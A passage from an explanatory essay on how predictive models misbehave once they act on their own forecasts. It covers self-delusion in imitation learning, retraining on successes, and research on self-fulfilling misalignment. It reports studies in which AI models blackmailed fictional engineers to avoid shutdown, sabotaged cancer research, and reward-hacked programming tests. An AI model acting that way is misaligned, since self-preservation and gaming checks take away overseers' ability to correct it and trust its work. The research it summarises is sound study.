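Counting only the bets on random decisions makes manipulation cheap. Suppose a coin flip decides 1% of cases, and in the rest officials choose the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who bids up their own price wins the contract through the officials' choice 79% of the time, but their bets count only 0.5% of the time. They could stake up to about 158 times what the contract is worth to them and still expect to profit. Honest traders who bet against them would have to tie up a lot of money for the same small chance of a payout.

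There is little evidence from real organizations about how large these biases are. In the 2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features. The bets depended on Ford testing those features. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that prices in the low and middle ranges were much too optimistic. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test a feature only if it was promising. But Ford told the researchers that some features never reached customers, and that it may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero. The apparent optimism could therefore partly reflect how Ford recorded the results.

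## Models that mistake their own actions for an expert's

The forecasts in the previous section went to people, who then decided what to do. A system can also act on its own forecasts. For example, developers record an expert at work, train a model to predict the expert's next action, and have the system do whatever the model predicts. A base model writes text this way, adding each token it predicts and then predicting the next one.

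*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) showed that a model that imitates an expert can go wrong even if it predicts the expert perfectly. The expert may have known a fact that the records leave out. The expert's actions are then evidence about that fact, but the model's own actions aren't, because the model chose them without knowing it. Self-delusion occurs when the model treats its own actions as evidence too.

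### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two closed boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Developers train a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

The model is an excellent forecaster. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens a box, the model predicts with certainty that the expert will get the prize, and it is always right, since P(prize | box 1) = P(prize | box 2) = 1.

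Now suppose the model has to open a box itself, without seeing where the prize is. It thinks the expert would be equally likely to open either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it continues to predict as before, it will be certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain with box 2. In fact, it will find the frog half the time. The location of the prize is a confounder, like severity in the hospital, and the correct calculation weights each location by its probability before the choice:

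P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

As in the hospital example, the problem disappears if the model's observations include the confounder. Ortega and colleagues note that in many tasks the observations reveal so much about the situation that self-delusion does little harm.

The correction also depends on what causes what. In a game where the expert opens a box at random and a hidden assistant always puts the prize into it, the records would look the same as before, but a model that opened a box itself would now be right to expect the prize.

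### Evidence the model should ignore

Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the observation that follows. A forecaster who watches the expert should revise its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(a | θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

An actor that chose a itself should use

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

Both sums run over the possible values θ′. The actor's formula leaves out the factor P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The actor didn't know θ, so its choice carries no information about θ, but it can still learn from what happens next. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, its formula gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 2. The forecaster's formula gives zero divided by zero, because an expert never finds the frog.

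Ortega and colleagues also give an example with less certainty. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained on this expert plays machine 3 first. Before playing, the model gives machine 3 a 20% chance of being the best. The probability it gives afterwards depends on which formula it uses.

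| Result of playing machine 3 | Forecaster's formula | Actor's formula |
|---|---|---|
| It pays out | 82% | 43% |
| It doesn't pay out | 33% | 8% |

With the forecaster's formula, the model becomes more confident in machine 3 even when its plays there lose, because it treats its own choice as an expert's, and an expert would seldom play a bad machine. Every further loss doubles the odds of machine 3 relative to any other machine. Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of 20 plays with each formula. Two of the three runs with the forecaster's formula settled on a wrong machine, while all three with the actor's formula were mostly playing the best machine by the end. Three runs are too few to show how often the error occurs, but the calculation explains why it persists.

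To choose its next action, the corrected model averages over what experts with different knowledge would do:

P(next action | do(past actions), observations) = Σ P(next action | θ) · P(θ | do(past actions), observations)

A simple way to draw an action from this distribution is to pick a value of θ at random, according to the model's current beliefs, and then do what an expert who knew that value would do. This is Thompson sampling, an old method for balancing trying things out against using what one already knows. A model that gives machine 3 an 8% chance of being the best will choose it with 8% probability. Under broad conditions, the model's behaviour converges to that of an expert who knows the true value of θ.

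When a language model writes text, the hidden fact can be anything the human authors knew and the model doesn't. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A person who wrote that name would probably have known the author, so the name in human-written text is good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. If the model continues from its own guess as if a person had written it, it will treat the guess as a fact.

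### Training a model to ignore its own choices

The formulas require a model of how θ, the actions and the observations depend on one another. A network trained to predict sequences has no such model that developers can edit. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training the network to learn the interventional probabilities directly, a method they call counterfactual teaching.

In each training game, only the expert sees θ. The model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The model's action goes into the history and determines what happens next. Afterwards, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the model receives a penalty of −log P(expert's action), which is larger the less probability the model gave that action. The model learns to predict observations in the usual way, from what actually happens.

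In the prize-or-frog problem, a model trained like this will open box 1 in many games and find the frog in half of them, so it can minimize its penalty only by giving the prize a 50% probability. Ortega and colleagues proved that, in general, a model that minimizes these penalties treats its past actions as interventions. The proof assumes the network is flexible enough to represent the right probabilities.

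This method needs an expert who knows θ and can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings of experts aren't enough. Suppose the expert in a recording opened box 1 but the model picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2, and the developers can't switch to another recording that starts with box 2, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and observations would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues pointed out that learning an adaptive policy from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden facts, but they left open how to do it.

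Conversations are more complicated because the same words can come from the user or the model. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word as a different symbol when the model generates it. A sequence of three yes-or-no symbols then has 64 possible histories instead of 8, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each. On this view, a model can keep its belief that experts who open a box find the prize, but it needs a separate belief about what happens when it opens a box itself.

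### Planning as if an average player will take over

A model can choose badly because it misjudges its own future behaviour, even when no facts about the world are hidden from it. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they play afterwards, and a player who starts with a diamond but later plays a heart always loses.

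Suppose developers train a model on players who choose every card at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because they have to play two more diamonds by chance, and those who start with a heart win half the time. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

A common way to turn such a model into a player is to tell it that the game ended in a win and have it play the cards it then predicts. It will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it will always play two more diamonds, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. Starting with a diamond would therefore guarantee this model a win, but it chooses its first card as if a random player will choose the others.

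Asking the model which first card makes a win more likely wouldn't help. It would correctly forecast that a diamond wins 25% of the time and a heart 50%, because those are the rates for the players it learned from. To get good advice, the user has to specify who will play the remaining cards.

### Retraining on successes

The problem shrinks if developers let the model play and retrain it on the games it wins. After the model's first attempt, a diamond always leads to a win and a heart does half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

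| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model told to expect a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, repeating this process leads to an optimal policy. The game must have a fixed starting point and finite numbers of situations, actions and rounds, and the player must see everything relevant about the current situation. Each game must either succeed or fail, and the result may depend only on the final situation and action. The original players must take every action in every situation at least occasionally. Each round of retraining must exactly reproduce the probabilities among successful games, which real training can only approximate.

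The proof is simplest for a game with a single choice. After k rounds, the probability of an action is proportional to

π₀(a) · P(success | a)ᵏ,

where π₀(a) is how often the original players chose it. As k grows, actions with a lower chance of success become negligible compared with the best ones. In longer games, the argument starts from the last choice and works backwards. Once the later choices are nearly optimal, the chance of success after each earlier action reflects good play. The assumption about the original players matters because an action that nobody took has a probability of zero, and no amount of retraining can raise it.

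Retraining can also remove self-delusion, and in principle one round is enough. A model retrained on records of which boxes it opened at random and what was inside will learn that its own choices lead to the prize half the time. This requires real outcomes that don't depend on what the model expected. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's writing goes back into its training data without such outcomes, the model will only confirm its own errors. For example, thousands of its guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper are not evidence of who wrote it.

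### Padlocks and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both ideas by training small networks on artificial games. The game for self-delusion was a padlock with 15 switches. A player could flip one switch per turn, and the padlock opened when the switches matched a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were always the same, while the last five varied from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 flips. A network trained on their games could learn the first ten digits but not the last five.

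The network nevertheless learned that when an expert finishes flipping switches, the lock opens. In a simpler version with three unknown digits, after flipping each of those switches once, it predicted with nearly 100% confidence that the lock would open, although it had tried only four of the eight combinations. The researchers then retrained the network on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted probabilities that the lock would open and the correct ones, which is zero when the two agree.

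| Network | Delusion measure | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then retrained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained from scratch on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining made the network's predictions much more realistic but hardly improved its play. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and flips each of the other five once will try 6 of the 32 possible combinations and open the lock about 19% of the time. Both networks trained on expert games did slightly worse, which suggests neither had learned to keep trying. The comparison with random play shows how much the expert games helped, even though they also taught the network to be overconfident.

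To study predictor-policy incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the network moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining on its own games and to 0.83 after two. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there, even though it was retrained only on games in which it had moved first.

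The theory predicts these gains, but the experiment doesn't show that reduced incoherence caused them. The researchers measured incoherence by how much the network's moves changed when they told it to expect a win. For games in which the network moved first, this measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees only that it will eventually approach zero. Players can also improve with practice for many other reasons.

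### When success was luck

A model told to expect success can also copy people who were merely lucky. In *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents*, a blog post on the same problem, 1,000 people try to turn $1,000 into $10,000. Five invest carefully, and all five succeed. The other 995 buy lottery tickets, and 45 of them succeed. A model that predicts what a successful person did will correctly assign a 90% probability to buying lottery tickets.

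By Bayes' rule, one can get from this forecast to a more useful one by dividing by how common each action was:

P(success | a) is proportional to P(a | success) / P(a).

For lottery tickets this ratio is 0.9 / 0.995 ≈ 0.9, and for careful investment it is 0.1 / 0.005 = 20. The post reports a test of this idea on GPT-2, an early language model, which had to write out the alphabet while skipping a given letter. Normally it failed for all 24 letters tested. It got 8 right when the next letter was instead whichever of five likely candidates the instruction had made more likely by the largest factor. But the correction wouldn't help in the card game, where random players do win more often after a heart.

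Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied this failure in Decision Transformers, networks that predict which action people took given the total reward they went on to receive. In one of their examples, a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The data contain both equally often, along with another gamble that never pays exactly 1. A network that is asked for a reward of 1 will gamble a third of the time, and its average reward will be

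⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data won't change this. Paster and colleagues proved that such a network can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a player reached it reveals nothing about the random events the player couldn't control. They therefore sort past games into groups so that a game's group reveals nothing about those events, then label each game with its group's average reward instead of its own. In three games with random elements, where the best possible average score was 1, this raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 for a gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 for Connect Four, and from 0.57 to 0.81 for the puzzle game 2048.

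Retraining on successes can also correct for luck. In the investment example, one round would raise careful investment from 10% to 71%, and a second to 98%. But the theorem concerns the chance of success, not the average reward. If developers counted only enormous winnings as success, each round would make the model more likely to gamble, even if most gamblers lost everything.

The developers' choice of which games to keep also matters. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analysed methods that label each game with the result it reached, whatever the player was aiming for. These methods find optimal policies if actions have predictable results, but can become unstable when there is randomness.

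Suppose a player has to produce result A in half the games and result B in the other half. The left button gives A 90% of the time, the right button gives A 40% of the time, and both otherwise give B. A model trained on random play will press left 69% of the time when asked for A. If it is repeatedly retrained on its own games, it will eventually press left only 36% of the time when asked for A. This happens because the model mostly presses right when asked for B, which often gives A by accident, and those games become examples of how to get A. If developers kept only the games in which the model was asked for A and got it, the model would press left close to 100% of the time when asked for A, as the theorem of Douglas and colleagues implies.

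### Language models that build on their own mistakes

The experiments on padlocks and tic-tac-toe used networks far smaller than current language models. Researchers have since found several similar effects in language models, but their tests rarely separate self-delusion from other causes.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 openly available models to see whether a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked something else about chess. The inserted answer changed the model's next answer, even though Armstrong had chosen it and it was therefore no evidence about chess. In each model, removing a single pattern of internal activity left at most 17% of the effect.

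The main version of the test asked models to answer like a random adult in an opinion survey. Some consistency is appropriate in that case, because a real person's opinions tend to go together. The test therefore shows that models use their own earlier answers as evidence, but not that doing so is always a mistake. Post-training didn't remove this influence. In three pairs of models, it increased the number of questions on which strengthening the pattern for "Yes" made a later "Yes" less likely.

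An arithmetic question has a correct answer whatever the model wrote before. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. At turn 100, they checked only whether the model added the latest number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the new answer wrong. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors.

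A forecaster can reasonably expect text that contains errors to continue with more errors. A person who has made many mistakes in a column of sums will probably make more, because the mistakes are evidence of how careful the writer is, which the forecaster can't observe directly. But an actor should add the next number correctly, whatever the earlier totals suggest about the writer. Larger models handled long conversations much better when the history was correct, but they remained sensitive to errors in it.

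Factual claims show a similar pattern. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long answers containing both supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest of four Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Despite the paper's title, the largest model was more reliable than the smallest in both situations. Its chance of making an unsupported claim after a supported one was 29%, compared with 74% for the smallest. These figures imply that its chance after an unsupported claim was also lower, at about 50% compared with 80%.

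Errors may also cluster because the model knows little about part of a topic. To test whether errors cause more errors, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities after an error, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. This supports a causal effect, but some of the improvement could have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

A model may fail a problem it can otherwise solve when the conversation contains its own earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved spatial reasoning problems with and without two of their own earlier mistakes in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between the two success rates was only 0.13, so its success on a problem without the mistakes only weakly predicted its success with them. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations don't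 measure how far accuracy fell.

### Whether training on their own actions helps language models

Sinha and colleagues found no such effect in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. These models were just as accurate when every earlier total was wrong. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, so they may have learned to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. But the reasoning models worked out each answer without referring back to their earlier ones, and removing the earlier turns helped other models too. The experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught the models to discount their own errors or just to ignore the history.

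Slot machine games allow a closer comparison with the theory. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of random choices in which one action appeared many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. A model that mistook each past choice for an expert's would behave this way, but so would one that simply copied frequent actions. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best action it had tried and leave others untested.

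Training the small model with reinforcement learning on its own actions reduced its tendency to choose the most frequent action in its history. In histories with up to ten repetitions, the rate fell from 70% to 35%. With many repetitions, the tendency remained strong. The same kind of training raised the model's average result at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

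Imitation also worked well in the slot machine games. Schmied and colleagues trained the small model on games played by a standard algorithm that favours actions with high average rewards and actions it has seldom tried. The model then did about as well as the algorithm. This fits the analysis by Ortega and colleagues, because the algorithm's choices depend only on past choices and rewards, which are also in the model's input, and not on hidden knowledge that the model could misread.

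However, training doesn't always produce good exploration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that both imitation and reinforcement learning brought language models close to the performance of Thompson sampling, but also made them more likely than untrained models to fail early by giving up exploration. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that retraining captures even very rare successes. In practice, a model that has almost stopped trying an action will produce few or no examples of it.

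*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested a possible way to avoid this expensive training: inserting mistakes into a model's examples and teaching it to correct them. This produced no significant improvement on simple artificial tasks. Even after detecting its own error, a model often repeated it. The main difficulty was that the inserted errors differed from on-policy errors, meaning those the model made when choosing its own outputs. Counterfactual teaching avoids this mismatch by putting the model's own actions into the training history, but it requires an expert who can say what the model should have done next.

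## Predictions about AI behaviour that a model then carries out

Language models learn from text that includes novels, news stories and research papers about AI, many of which describe AIs that deceive people or resist shutdown. By learning to predict this text, a base model learns how people expect AI systems to behave. If developers then have it continue a text as "an AI assistant", these expectations help determine what it does.

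Suppose that in a model's training text, 60% of stories about an AI facing shutdown involve a rogue AI and the others involve a loyal one. Rogue AIs resist shutdown in 90% of their stories and loyal AIs in 5%. If the beginning of a new story doesn't reveal which kind of AI it is about, a forecaster should put the chance of resistance at

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%.

A 56% chance that an AI facing shutdown will resist is the right forecast for stories. It may be far too high for real AI systems, because writers have little reason to describe an AI that someone switched off without incident. But if a company tells the model that it is an AI assistant facing shutdown, and a computer carries out whatever the model writes next, the assistant will resist 56% of the time, even though that number only reflects what people like to write about.

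When a model produces an assistant's behaviour by predicting it, the prediction comes true without anyone having to react to it. A forecast of a bank run, by contrast, can cause one only if customers hear it and react. If records of the assistant's behaviour enter the training data of later models, they will support the same prediction again.

### Turner's hypothesis

In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the concern that training a powerful model to predict text about powerful models with bad goals makes that model more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Turner called this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers intended.

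Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives two examples of how models can act on descriptions of AI in their training data. In one experiment, a model learned from sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When researchers told it that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The other example is accidental. Anthropic reported that a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of the company's research on deception.

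Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", but that the mechanism was probably real. Turner noted that AI misbehaviour often looks like what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, but they may also have been accurate, or researchers may mainly find the misbehaviour they look for.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AIs. If such stories do turn out to have an important effect on how models behave, the group wants AI companies to clean their training data, since nobody could stop the whole world from discussing the danger. The "drop in the ocean" argument is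 a good reason for a writer not to worry about one more story, but it doesn't show that all the existing stories together have little effect.

### Training models on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a second stage called midtraining. The models' training data differed only in its text about AI.

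One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove nearly everything about AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus millions of documents written by language models. These made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and film plots about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

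The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI risk, and 1,503 based on a textbook. The added documents described situations like those in the first set. The researchers held back the textbook questions to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

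The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The post-training figures are for models told that they were helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

| Training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
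| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than removing documents about AI. The effect carried over to the textbook questions and persisted through post-training and further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. Scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

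The documents about misaligned AIs had a weaker effect, raising misaligned answers to the article questions by six points but making no difference on the textbook questions. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on these documents did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed early to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to target.

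Timing seems to matter a lot. When the researchers added the misalignment documents only during midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned answer to 60% of the textbook questions. When they added them in a short final stage after midtraining, it chose the misaligned answer to 68%. After post-training, both models still gave misaligned answers to 38% of these questions, compared with 31% for the unfiltered model. These results support Turner's hypothesis better than the main experiment does, but nobody has explained why about ten times as much of this material, spread throughout training, had a smaller effect.

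### What the scores measure

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time. A model that always picked the first option would too, since the researchers presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered model favoured one position most strongly, so its score of 45% may partly reflect confusion about the questions. The difference between 45% and 51% is therefore hard to interpret, although confusion can't explain scores of 60% or 68%.

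The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs. The scores also measure which answer a small model picks, not whether it would carry out a multi-step deception. Two ordinary models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, gave misaligned answers to only 8% and 13% of the article questions after their own post-training, so adding the documents may be one of several ways to get a good score.

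A commenter on the blog post announcing *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The textbook questions only partly address this, because the same model wrote them in the same format and on related topics. Tice and colleagues also tried fictional stories about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories did much worse than the main documents, perhaps because they had less in common with the test, or because most of their text was about plot and scenery.

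Another commenter argued that the main danger is that a capable AI with goals of its own might seek power even if it had never read about an AI doing so, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. The experiment doesn't test this, since it measures only the effect of text about AI.

### A larger model with more training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 documents about misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then used examples and reinforcement learning to train all three to reason about mathematics, programming and similar problems, but gave them no safety training.

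On the questions from the original experiment, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and all three chose the aligned answer much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had. The copy that had read about aligned AIs and the copy that had read about misaligned AIs did about equally well in five of seven chat tests, and each did better in one of the other two. The three copies didn't differ significantly on average in tests where the model had to act, such as programming tasks it could pass only by cheating.

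In the chat tests, the copy that read about misaligned AIs behaved as well as or better than the copy that read neither kind of document. It should have behaved worse if models simply imitated the AIs they read about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make a model more aware of how AIs can go wrong, so that it learns good behaviour more quickly in later training. The researchers also note that they may have used too few documents. Because they left out safety training, which companies normally include, the results don't show how the documents and safety training would work together.

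Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiment, has also become more cautious. It now writes that its method is not "a one-size-fits-all solution" and considers long reinforcement learning a more likely source of misalignment. If a training task rewards a model for appearing to succeed, the model can learn to deceive regardless of how it previously expected AIs to behave. Geodesic is now studying whether a model that starts out expecting AIs to behave well is less likely to learn this.

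### Documents and stories about a good AI

In earlier tests by Anthropic, models from several developers blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail test put the model in control of an email account. The researchers concluded that in situations its safety training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, so it treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

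In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. The name "Claude" seems to make the loyal character from the shutdown example more likely, though the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, and afterwards on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. In a larger experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through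 later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

These results fit Turner's hypothesis, but no control model was trained on other documents about AI instead of the stories. In OpenAI's experiment, even training on documents about misaligned AIs led to less blackmail than training without the documents. Some of the improvement at Anthropic might therefore have come from training on more text about AI and ethics, regardless of how the AIs in the stories behaved. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what makes such stories work.

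Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The stories likewise described their characters' reasons and feelings. This may be why they worked better than the fiction Tice and colleagues tried, but it may also be because Anthropic's models were far more capable.

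Documents may matter mostly because they change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow. Two models then given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that, in a similar combination for Gemini 3 Flash, training on example conversations made the desired traits robust.

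### Knowing about misconduct without expecting it of oneself

In a comment on *Alignment Pretraining*, the researcher Arun Jose objected that removing text about AI from the training data also removes knowledge that people may need a model to have. One of his examples was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in a task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A model that had never read about reward hacking might try it less often, but if it discovered it anyway, it might draw worse conclusions about what kind of AI it was. The paper's team replied that they don't recommend filtering, partly because a model that knew little about AI would be worse at safety research and at advising policymakers.

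The shutdown example suggests a way to keep the knowledge. The 56% forecast combines how often rogue AIs resist, 90%, with how likely it is that the AI in question is rogue, 60%. A model that monitors other AIs needs an accurate value for the first number, and has no reason to change it when it starts to act. Only the second number needs to be different when the model itself is the AI in question. If that falls to 2%, the assistant will resist only

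0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 7%

of the time, while its forecasts about rogue AIs stay the same.

Current models can predict what a misaligned AI would do without choosing it themselves, at least in multiple-choice tests. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, it chose the misaligned answer to fewer than 1% of their questions. When they asked it what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that answer 99% of the time. Removing ordinary text about AI from the training data of their own models also helped little. Among models trained on text about well-behaved AIs, it reduced misaligned answers to the article questions only from 9% to 7%, measured after post-training.

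It is less clear what a model should predict about itself. Suppose an earlier version of a model resorted to blackmail in 65% of tests, and its successor is almost identical. An engineer deciding whether to give the successor access to company email should expect it to behave similarly, and the successor should predict the same if the engineer asks it for a forecast. But the record gives the successor no reason to blackmail anyone, just as a history of skipped gym sessions is no reason to skip the next one. A base model that acts on its forecasts can't ignore such a record when it acts, because it chooses actions only by forecasting them.

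Training can teach a model about a good character without making it fully identify with that character. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference remained after training on good examples, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it.

A model can also state a belief about AI that doesn't govern what it learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model endorsed this view and defended it when challenged. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, which taught the model to cheat. If it had really stopped associating cheating with bad AIs, cheating shouldn't have affected the rest of its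 behaviour. Instead, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

By contrast, telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that documents could create a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical view. They think it is hard to override the model's existing associations with documents.

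Later training can also turn a model's knowledge of bad characters into behaviour. All four main models in the experiment by Tice and colleagues became broadly misaligned after training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Earlier training on text about well-behaved AIs did not reliably prevent this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) suggests that training on harmful advice attaches a character from pretraining to the role of assistant, rather than creating a new one. In the shutdown example, such training would raise the 2% again.

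O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prevent this by training a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only when a newly invented token is present. They then trained it to give harmful advice, with the token in its instructions. When they tested it without the token, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time and misbehaved in 17% of broader tests. For a model trained with the same instructions but without the documents, the figures were 49% and 41%.

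The separation was incomplete, because instructions that resembled those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The method also didn't work reliably on a smaller and a larger model. It was no better than a simpler approach that needs no special documents and instead uses training instructions that describe the assistant as deliberately giving harmful advice.

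## What a forecaster should keep and relearn when it starts to act

Training on new text changed how models behaved, but nobody chose in advance which beliefs should change and which should stay. Causal models give a rule for choosing. They represent whatever the system tracks as the product of separate mechanisms, as in the hospital example. When the system begins to act, only the mechanism that used to choose the action has to change.

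### Replacing one mechanism

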